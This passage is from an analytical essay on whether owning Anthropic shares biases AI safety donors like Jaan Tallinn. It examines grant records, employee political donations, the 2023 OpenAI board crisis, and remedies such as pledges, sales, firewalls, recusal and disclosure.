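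The second-largest grant in 2025, also about $1.6 million, went to the AI Policy Institute, which uses opinion polls to argue for regulation. Two sponsors of California's SB 53, Encode and the Secure AI Project, received about $900,000 between them. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, which wanted the government to license the most advanced models, got $288,000.

PauseAI and ControlAI, two groups that campaign openly against the development of superhuman AI, are on neither list. That doesn't show that Tallinn turned them down, because the fund mostly considers groups that apply and publishes most, but not all, of its grants.

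Tallinn also gives money outside these rounds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page lists more than $16 million in 2024, including $4 million for safety research at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and $1 million for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for AI laws. Another $500,000 went to a company designing chips with built-in "governors" that could enforce limits on how people use them. Such chips could make a coordinated pause workable, because a pause would need some way to detect violations.

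Tallinn has also supported critics of Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi newsletter and thinks Anthropic's listing document plays down the danger, received an unconditional gift of $200,000 in 2024. Tallinn is also the main funder of SaferAI, which rates labs on how they manage risk. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's rating three times, most recently to about 1.7 out of 5, although Anthropic still ranks first. The article nevertheless objects to the arrangement because an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI and the group publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. I agree that it should publish one, but the three downgrades suggest that Tallinn's funding hasn't bought Anthropic favorable ratings.

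None of this looks like Tallinn protecting his shares, but the shares may still have affected his giving. He might have given MIRI $5 million if he had owned bonds instead.

Tallinn's policy also remains mostly untested. The $34.3 million from 2025 is about 0.2 percent of what his Anthropic stake was worth at the listing price. He has said that a lack of cash and the price of cryptocurrency limit his giving, and that about half of it doesn't appear on the fund's website. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026, partly for new themes such as climate change and animal welfare. If he sells a large part of the stake, his later grants will show much more about him than those so far.

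### Other funders

Other funders publish less that can be compared directly. The table combines different periods and purposes, so only large differences mean much:

| Funder | Stake in a lab | What the money paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, through his fund | About 1% of Anthropic | $34.3 million in 2025, including $1.6 million for a group that wants a halt |
| Coefficient Giving | Its main donors gave theirs to a nonprofit in 2025 | About $336 million for AI safety since 2017 |
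| OpenAI Foundation | A large part of OpenAI | $250 million, announced in May 2026, for "secure and abundant economic futures" |
| Hansjörg Wyss and other foreign donors | Not known | Nearly $40 million for groups that want a moratorium on data centres |

The Coefficient Giving figure comes from *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which elsewhere gives the same $336 million as Coefficient Giving's total for all causes. That total is actually billions of dollars, so the AI figure may be wrong too. By the article's count, about $25 million has gone to Redwood Research, which does technical work, and about $1.5 million went to the predecessor of the evaluator METR in 2022. Longview Philanthropy, which advises many donors, has directed another $198 million towards reducing AI risk.

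Transformer reported that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". But grantmakers may have other reasons, such as thinking that protests don't work or that a pause is impossible. Funding can also fall for groups whose work is useful to labs, such as Redwood, whose annual revenue dropped from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024.

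The donors in the last row paid for something close to what Tallinn's critic recommended. Their gifts, which Transformer reported in May 2026, totalled more than Tallinn's whole 2025 round. A ban on new data centres would hurt frontier labs, but the gifts are weak evidence of what donors do when they have no lab shares to protect. Many opponents of data centres care about electricity bills or water, and the groups may have spent much of the money on other campaigns.

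Legal limits also explain some of the gaps. An American private foundation can give general support to a charity that lobbies, but it can't earmark the money for lobbying. Foreigners can't give to American candidates or super PACs, which is presumably why Tallinn, an Estonian citizen, isn't on the lists of election donors. But foreigners can fund groups that argue about policy, as Wyss did.

Policy advocacy is also hard to distinguish from campaigning. Public First Action, the nonprofit that Anthropic supports, told voters in an advertisement that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call him about AI safeguards. Transformer explained that the advertisement may not count as political activity under tax rules, because it doesn't tell anyone how to vote.

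The law allows foundations to pay for research on how to enforce a pause, or for public education about why one might be necessary. A large foundation that funds neither has chosen not to, whether because of its donors' shares or its honest view of what works.

### Will Anthropic's money starve its critics?

The essay that traced Anthropic's wealth back to effective altruism also made a forecast in March 2026. It expects donors with Anthropic shares to favour groups whose work is compatible with the company's business. Groups that want binding limits would then fall behind, although nobody had planned it. The essay proposes three signs to look for within five years:

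1. Money from Anthropic shares makes up more than 40 percent of funding for AI safety nonprofits.
2. Groups that have recommended binding limits on frontier AI grow more slowly than the field as a whole.
3. METR's budget grows more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR finds large government or other non-industry funding.

The essay's argument would be wrong, by its own standard, if more than half of the funding came from outside the industry and safety groups' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic.

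It is too early to apply the first test, because most staff can't give away their shares until 2027. But the threshold is low. If other donors gave the $1.6 billion that one author guessed for 2026, Anthropic shareholders would need to give about $1.1 billion a year to meet it, or roughly 1 percent of what the founders have pledged. The forecast could easily pass this test even if no critic lost money.

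Tallinn's grants provide a first, very partial answer to the second test, and it goes against the forecast. Between 2024 and 2025, his fund's total giving grew by 81 percent, while its funding for groups that want a halt or binding rules grew by 115 percent. However, that result depends on one grant, to MIRI. Without it, funding for these groups grew by 48 percent, well below the fund's overall growth. Also, most of the fortune Tallinn was giving from had not yet come from Anthropic.

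The test also treats all binding limits alike. Anthropic itself is a large donor to Public First Action, which wants stricter regulation. Donors with shares might give generously to groups that seek rules Anthropic can accept and nothing to groups that want it to stop. Their average giving across both kinds of group could then look high even though the second kind received nothing.

METR complicates the third test because its rules against taking money from labs could slow its budget's growth whatever donors prefer. The rules also cover people it works with on major decisions about risk, but they don't seem to exclude outside shareholders. Tallinn's fund recommended $204,000 for METR in 2024 and $548,000 in 2025, most of it as a matching pledge.

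The essay concedes that its forecast depends on Anthropic's staff giving in similar ways, and that they may not. It points out that drug company employees often donate to groups that criticise the industry.

### Employees' political gifts

Lab employees' political donations provide some evidence of how far people with shares follow their employer. Anthropic's staff had made 302 donations to campaigns, worth more than $880,000, by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* (2026). The donors gave an average of about $12,500 each. American law allows a person to give a candidate $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election, so many of these employees were giving the legal maximum to several candidates.

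The two main recipients were Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and received $186,000, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and received more than $110,000. OpenAI's staff gave more than $300,000 in the same period, and many of the largest donors appear to work on safety. From April to June, employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to Public First's super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

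The gifts from OpenAI's staff are more informative than those from Anthropic's. OpenAI's president helped pay for the network that spent $8 million against Bores, but 16 OpenAI employees gave Bores $86,000 directly, and an OpenAI employee gave $200,000 to an outside group supporting him. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that these employees were "not blindly following what their employers are doing". Anthropic's employees mostly supported politicians whose laws their employer could accept, so their gifts don't show whether they would go against the company.

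Owning shares and giving to politicians doesn't make employees funders like Tallinn, because they also have a salary, a boss and colleagues to think about. Judging by the averages, only about 70 of Anthropic's roughly 3,000 staff at the time made these gifts. The laws that Bores and Wiener wrote also cost large labs very little. The gifts therefore show that some shareholders will pay for mild regulation of their own industry, but not that they would pay for a pause. However, more than 1,200 lab employees did sign the July letter asking for a way to slow down.

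### The revolt at OpenAI

OpenAI employees with shares behaved very differently in November 2023. The company's directors fired Sam Altman, saying they had lost confidence in him. The directors had no legal duty to increase profits for shareholders. OpenAI's valuation of more than $80 billion seemed likely to collapse, and nearly all of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave. Five days after the firing, Altman was chief executive again and, by TIME's count, two of the three directors who had fired him resigned. TIME attributes this to pressure from Microsoft, venture capital firms and OpenAI's staff, "who held valuable equity in the company".

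This is the clearest case of people with shares in a frontier lab defeating a board that existed to put its mission first. But the employees had reasons to object besides their shares. The directors explained their decision badly, many of the staff liked Altman, and anyone who refused to sign would have stood out. An employee with no shares might also have signed, to keep their job or stay with their colleagues.

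Anthropic's investors and customers spent that weekend asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't. They evidently cared whether a board could remove a successful chief executive, but we can't tell from this what the safety funders among the investors wanted.

### Why the record can't show cause

People tend to invest in labs they already trust. In a hypothetical group of 100 donors, 60 trust a lab and 40 don't. Half of the donors who trust the lab buy its shares, but only a tenth of the others do. Whether or not they own shares, donors who trust the lab give 5 percent of their money to campaigns for a pause, and the others give 30 percent.

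The 34 shareholders then give an average of about 8 percent to those campaigns, and the 66 other donors about 19 percent. Anyone who compared the two groups would think that owning shares had cut support for a pause by more than half, even though it had no effect.

Selection can also hide a real effect of owning shares. Tallinn was worried about AI long before he invested, and probably more worried than most donors. His shares could have made him much less willing to pay for a pause and still left him more willing than the average donor who owns none.

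A better test would compare the same funder before and after giving up a stake. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna gave up their Anthropic stake in 2025, so researchers could check whether Coefficient Giving later paid for more work that might hurt the company. AI also became much more capable in those years, which could have changed any funder's grants, so researchers would need to compare Coefficient Giving with a funder who kept a stake throughout. If, for example, campaigns for a pause rose from 2 to 6 percent of Coefficient Giving's AI grants and from 2 to 5 percent of the other funder's, giving up the shares would explain at most one percentage point of the rise.

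Even this comparison would cover only part of the question. Moskovitz and Tuna can no longer profit personally, but the nonprofit they gave the shares to may still have more to donate if Anthropic does well.

Funders who sell by choice are harder to learn from, because some will sell after losing faith in the lab. Sales for unrelated reasons, such as taking a government job that requires selling the shares, would be more useful.

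Anthropic matches gifts from longer-serving staff three to one and gifts from newer staff one to one, which allows another comparison. People who joined just before and just after the cut-off probably have similar beliefs, but the earlier group can direct twice as much to charity for each share they pledge. If the earlier group gave a smaller part of its donations to groups that want Anthropic to stop, expecting to have more to donate would be a likely cause.

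Tallinn's fund could run a third test. Its evaluators score the same applications, so if they disclosed which AI shares they own, the fund could check whether shareholders give lower scores to work that threatens the lab they own shares in. If an evaluator with Anthropic shares scored a campaign against Anthropic lower than a similar campaign against OpenAI, the difference would be hard to explain by a general dislike of campaigns. But the evaluator might still trust Anthropic more, so the fund would learn most from evaluators who bought or sold shares between rounds.

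## Would selling, diversifying or pledging the shares remove the pull?

A donor who pledges shares to charity no longer stands to gain personally, but still wants a larger budget for grants. Selling the shares removes most of both motives, though the donor could miss out on a lot of money if AI transforms the economy. Neither step reliably corrects beliefs that owning the shares has already distorted.

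### What a pledge leaves behind

A donor who makes a binding pledge can't keep the pledged money, however high the share price goes. The founders' promises are weaker because, as Canelakes (2026) notes in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, they aren't legally binding. Some staff have made binding pledges, including the Anthropic employee who doubted that his shares affected him. He has committed half of them to charity, the most that the company will match.

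Suppose a donor has made a binding pledge to spend a $1 billion stake on AI safety, and a proposed policy would cut the value of the stake by 40 percent. She loses nothing herself, but her future grants shrink by $400 million. Whether she should accept that depends on what the grants would have achieved. The researcher who guessed that 7 percent of Anthropic would go to good safety work also made a rough guess about this. Another $1 billion would lower the chance of an AI takeover by 15 basis points, or 0.15 percentage points. (In a takeover, AI systems seize control from people, whether or not anyone survives.) The lost grants are then worth

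0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 percentage points of risk

An impartial donor should therefore accept the loss for any policy that lowers the risk by more than 0.06 percentage points. Even if the grants would do ten times as much good as the researcher guessed, the threshold would be only 0.6 points. Someone who thinks a pause would reduce the chance of a takeover from 10 percent to 9 percent should support the pause in either case.

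But the policy would also shrink other donors' budgets. The researcher's earlier guess implies an expected $105 billion for safety work from Anthropic shares, so a 40 percent fall in their value would mean $42 billion less. The researcher expected money on that scale to do less good per dollar, since funding safety nonprofits until superintelligence arrives would take only about $7 billion in today's money. The next large use would be buying computing power for safety work while AI is improving very fast, which the researcher guessed would lower the risk by about 4 basis points per $1 billion. At that rate, losing $42 billion would raise the risk by about 1.7 percentage points, so an impartial donor might reasonably oppose a policy that lowered it by only one point. The researcher called several of these figures unstable, so the calculation illustrates how to weigh the loss but doesn't reliably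 show whether the policy is worth it.

A donor with no shares who wanted AI safety to be well funded would do the same calculation. The Anthropic employee thinks he would have 99 percent as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed if he owned no shares, because his colleagues have pledged vastly more than he has, mostly to causes he also supports. His argument works only for donors who agree with their colleagues about where the money should go. If a donor wants to fund protests against AI labs and her colleagues don't, her own shares matter a great deal to her plans.

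An impartial donor can want a larger budget and still make the right decision, but a distorted belief about the policy can lead her to the wrong one. Suppose a policy would lower the risk by half a percentage point. The donor with the $1 billion stake, counting only her own grants, would wrongly oppose it only if she underestimated its benefit by at least 88 percent. If the policy would lower the risk by a tenth of a point, underestimating the benefit by 40 percent would be enough. A moderate bias is therefore most likely to change her mind about policies with moderate benefits, and a pledge doesn't correct that bias.

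A matched pledge weakens an employee's personal motive to want a high share price but strengthens the charitable one. If an early Anthropic employee with 10,000 shares pledges half of them, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged, 20,000 shares go to charity and the employee keeps 5,000. A $1 fall in the price then costs the employee $5,000 instead of $10,000, but costs the charities $20,000.

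Pledging a fixed sum would have the opposite effect. Suppose the owner of a $1 billion stake promises charities $800 million in cash instead of 80 percent of the shares, and the price falls by 20 percent. The charities still get $800 million, but the owner is left with nothing. If the owner had pledged shares, the same fall would have cost them only $40 million. A fixed promise gives charities a more predictable budget, but it gives the donor a stronger personal reason to protect the share price.

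### The argument over selling

Before Anthropic's listing, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours warned that a crash in AI shares could halve some safety donors' wealth. In the discussion that followed, a critic urged these donors to sell their shares for ethical reasons, comparing them to climate donors who invest in oil companies.

The critic suspected that many donors would keep finding reasons to put off supporting a pause until their Anthropic shares had risen another tenfold and they had sold them. Someone suggested holding the shares in a donor-advised fund so that the donors couldn't profit personally. The critic replied that this wouldn't remove the conflict, because few donors would turn down the chance to give away a billion dollars.

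The critic also argued that money still unspent when a catastrophe kills everyone does no good. On this view, it makes little sense to weigh the extra donations against the harm from the bias, because if the bias stops enough people from acting in time, nobody will be alive to spend the donations.

Todd agreed that the shares could bias donors and make them less credible. He said he was pretty worried about this, but he thought selling would cost too much. He supposed that AI companies made up 5 percent of a stock index and that transformative AI would raise this to at least 50 percent. About half of his own investments in shares were in AI companies, especially chip makers.

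To see what that means, take an index worth $100, with $5 in AI companies and $95 in everything else. If the index triples to $300 and each group is then worth $150, investors end up with:

| Investment | Growth | Compared with AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares | 30 times | 100% |
| The whole index | 3 times | 10% |
| Everything except AI | 1.6 times | 5% |

A donor who held only the index would give up 90 percent of what AI shares would have earned, and one who avoided AI entirely would give up 95 percent. Todd doubted that the bias was bad enough to make donors' money a tenth as useful, though he felt uneasy about that conclusion.

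Todd's estimate applies only if AI transforms the economy, so it isn't an average over all possible outcomes. It also depends on AI companies starting at 5 percent of the index. If they already made up 20 percent, the same rise to 50 percent would cost the index investor 60 percent instead of 90. If some of the rise came from companies that hadn't listed yet, today's AI shareholders wouldn't receive all of it.

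Todd and the critic mainly disagreed about when money would be useful. The critic thought AI shares might soar only months before a catastrophe, leaving almost no time to spend the gains. Todd thought that unless a catastrophe was very likely, donors could still do a lot of good after AI had transformed the economy, including for causes other than AI safety. Someone who agrees with the critic about the timing should sell even at a large financial cost.

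Todd's comparison also leaves out what funders do besides giving money. Ten times the budget could more than make up for somewhat worse grants, but it might not make up for publicly opposing a pause that would have prevented a catastrophe.

### Mission hedging against an ordinary portfolio

In 2022 an effective altruist investor compared mission hedging through AI shares with an ordinary diversified portfolio and concluded that the hedge usually did worse.

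Share prices follow technical progress only loosely. Correlation measures how closely two things move together, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The investor found a correlation of about 0.2 between an industry's revenue and its share returns. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI benchmarks, hardly more than the 0.15 for the main American stock index. The investor thought that even a carefully built hedge would probably not exceed a correlation of 0.5.

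The earlier example, in which AI shares did 260 million units of good on average and bonds 200 million, assumed that the share price was perfectly correlated with the pace of AI progress. With a correlation of 0.2, the shares would rise to $160 million in 60 percent of the fast cases and 40 percent of the slow ones, and fall to $40 million in the rest. They would then be worth an average of $112 million when progress was fast and $88 million when it was slow. At three units of good per dollar in the fast case and one in the slow case, the shares would do 212 million units of good on average, so the benefit of hedging would fall from 60 million units to 12 million.

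The second reason is that donors can borrow to invest more in a safer portfolio. The investor expected a mixture of global shares and bonds to earn 5 percent a year with a volatility of 9 percent. (Volatility measures how much returns vary.) A group of AI shares would earn 7 percent with a volatility of 25 percent. If borrowing costs 2 percent, a donor can use it to raise either investment to a volatility of 30 percent:

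- Global portfolio: 3.33 × 5% − 2.33 × 2% = 12%
- AI shares: 1.2 × 7% − 0.2 × 2% = 8%

The global portfolio earns four percentage points more a year for the same volatility. In the example, that extra return would outweigh the hedge's remaining benefit within two years.

The result assumes, among other things, that a dollar becomes more useful in proportion to the speed of AI progress, which the investor admitted was hardly more than a guess. It also assumes that donors can borrow cheaply and tolerate severe losses. A diversified portfolio this volatile would have lost about 85 percent of its value in the Great Depression.

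Borrowing costs matter most. If a loan cost 5 percent and nothing else changed, the global portfolio would earn only 5 percent, compared with 7.4 percent for the AI shares. That exaggerates the difference, because bonds also pay more when interest rates are high. But a donor who can't borrow, or can borrow only at a high interest rate, has a better reason to hedge, and the investor also thought such donors probably should.

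Expecting AI shares to beat the market can also reverse the result. Under one set of assumptions fairly unfavourable to hedging, AI shares had to beat the market by only one percentage point a year to look better than the global portfolio. To look better than a more sophisticated portfolio, they had to beat the market by 3 to 10 points. Buying AI shares for higher returns is ordinary investing, as the investor pointed out, since the donor expects to get richer on average and not just when money is most needed.

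The investor estimated a 70 percent chance that safety donors shouldn't add to their mission hedges. That estimate ignores any effect of the shares on the donor's judgement. It also applies to shares in a group of AI companies, which should track the field's progress better than Anthropic shares alone. A funder who keeps a large Anthropic stake and calls it a mission hedge therefore has a weaker case than one who owns a range of AI shares.

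### Selling after the lock-up

The various remedies affect different channels:

| Measure | Personal wealth | Donation budget | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding pledge of shares | Closes it for the pledged part | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |
| Selling and buying unrelated assets | Closes it | Closes most of it | May weaken it slowly |
| Spreading money across AI companies | Weakens loyalty to one lab | Weakens loyalty to one lab | Probably weakens attachment to one lab |
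| Firewall between shareholders and grantmakers | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Keeps the shareholder's beliefs out of grant decisions |
| Recusal | Closes it for some decisions | Closes it for some decisions | Closes it for some decisions |
| Disclosure | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Helps others allow for it, if they can |

Selling is becoming easier. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that insiders will be free to sell about 1.6 billion shares by 2 February and another 1.7 billion after the annual results. Forbes' estimate of Jaan Tallinn's stake implies that he holds about 188 million shares. Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, so he could probably sell his stake over several months without overwhelming the market, though a sale by a famous safety funder might worry other investors.

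Anthropic requires most staff to have written trading plans, which could help with the critic's complaint that donors always want to wait. Employees can't immediately change a plan in response to a headline, according to Mint. An employee who schedules the sale of all their shares has less chance to hold out for another gain, but they still benefit from a high share price until the last sale.

Donors usually do better to donate shares than to sell them and donate the proceeds. In the United States, a donor who gives shares to charity avoids tax on the increase in their value and can generally deduct their full market price. If an early employee sells $1 million of shares that cost almost nothing and owes 30 percent tax on the gain, about $700,000 is left for charity. A charity that receives the shares instead can sell them for the full $1 million. But if the shares go to a donor-advised fund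 that keeps them, the amount the donor can later grant still depends on Anthropic's share price.

Before the listing, Manifold Markets' *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* suggested that an outside donor who wanted to invest in Anthropic could pay an employee cash for the financial interest in shares the employee couldn't sell. The employee could give the cash away immediately, and the outside donor would keep the investment. As of April 2025, Anthropic wasn't very interested. The swap would also have moved the conflict of interest to the outside donor, which helps only if that donor has less influence over decisions about Anthropic.

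Safety donors collectively own so much of Anthropic that many should probably sell some of their shares even if owning them creates no bias. They also have a reason to spend the money soon. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that much of the best spending now would prepare donors to give more, and more effectively, when AI starts to improve very fast. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that ordinary grants already do much of this preparation, because new groups need years to work out what to do and to grow. A donor who waits for the highest share price may find few groups ready to use the money.

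How much of the pull remains after a sale depends on what the donor buys with the proceeds. Suppose the donor with the $1 billion stake sells it and buys an index in which AI companies make up a fifth of the value. If a policy then cuts all AI shares by 40 percent, she loses $80 million instead of $400 million. If she owned only assets unrelated to AI, she would lose nothing. If she bet against AI shares, she would profit from a pause and have a conflict of interest in the opposite direction.

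Even after a complete sale, her beliefs might not change quickly. In the Israeli experiment, the effect on political views was still visible a year later.

Giving up shares can also reduce an employee's influence. In the discussion about Joe Carlsmith's shares, one participant suggested that colleagues might listen more to someone asking for an expensive precaution if that person would lose money along with them. The same participant thought that people who speak to the public should avoid owning shares, because outsiders struggle to tell what is in a company's interest. The concern about outsiders probably matters more for most safety funders, who mainly deal with governments and nonprofits.

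### Firewalls and recusal

A funder who can't sell can let someone else choose the grants. Under a strict firewall, the shareholder provides the money but can't suggest projects, veto them or remove a grantmaker who funds a campaign against the lab. An ordinary donor-advised fund doesn't meet this standard, because the donor still advises on where the money goes.

The grantmakers might still try to please the shareholder if they hope for more money next year. The shareholder could reduce this problem by giving them five years of funding in cash at the start. Their budget then wouldn't depend on Anthropic's share price or on a yearly decision by the shareholder. But the grantmakers should also have no large lab holdings of their own, or they would have the same conflict of interest.

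Such an arrangement might also make critics of Anthropic less nervous about applying. A published rule that shareholders never see applications would reassure them more than a promise to be fair.

Recusal is narrower, since it only keeps people out of the decisions their conflict could affect and leaves those decisions to others. It suits a panel like the one that advises Tallinn's fund. If three of the panel's twelve evaluators owned Anthropic shares, the other nine could still score a campaign against Anthropic.

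Recusal works less well for Tallinn because so many AI safety grants could affect his stake. A grant for model testing may help Anthropic's reputation, and a grant for a pause campaign may hurt its growth. If he stayed out of only the campaign decision, he could still put so much money into testing that little was left for the campaign. For recusal to work, someone else would have to decide how to divide the money between the two kinds of work.

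### Disclosure

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but experiments suggest that it can do harm. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people don't discount biased advice enough even when they know about the adviser's conflict of interest. Disclosure can also make the advice worse, because some advisers feel entitled to exaggerate once they have warned their audience, and some exaggerate to offset the scepticism they expect.

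In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) reproduced this effect with a guessing game. Guessers estimated the number of filled dots in a large grid but could see only a small corner of it, while their advisers knew the answer was 409. The guessers earned $5 for an estimate within 10 dots of the truth, but the advisers earned the most if the estimate was at least 100 dots too high. When advisers had to disclose how they were paid, they recommended numbers that were 92 dots too high on average, compared with 29 when they kept it secret. Only 13 percent of guessers were right after a disclosure, compared with 27.5 percent without one.

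In a second experiment, advisers could choose to be paid for accuracy instead. Without disclosure, 63 percent chose the payment that rewarded misleading advice, compared with 33 percent when they knew they would have to disclose their choice. With disclosure, the average advice was 8 dots too high rather than 62, and 35 percent of guessers were right rather than 14 percent. Most of the advisers who chose to be paid for accuracy gave ethical reasons, even though the other payment was higher on average.

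This difference matters for Anthropic's shareholders because many of them can't avoid the conflict until the lock-up ends. A funder who announces a locked-up stake is like an adviser in the first experiment. Once the funder can sell, having to publish the size of the stake every year might persuade them to do so. Disclosure rules may therefore work better after the lock-up than during it.

But this depends on the funder seeing a problem. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. An adviser who earns more when someone guesses wrong can easily recognise the conflict. A funder who sincerely believes that Anthropic's success will make the world safer may see nothing wrong with keeping the shares, and people who trust the funder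 may agree.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who hears it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's dissertation from the same research, warns that an audience may feel obliged to serve an interest that an adviser has openly declared. A nonprofit that learns its main donor has $1 billion of Anthropic shares might become more hesitant to propose anything that would lower their value. Funders could avoid this by publishing their holdings for outside researchers to examine and promising in writing that criticism of the lab won't affect a grant.
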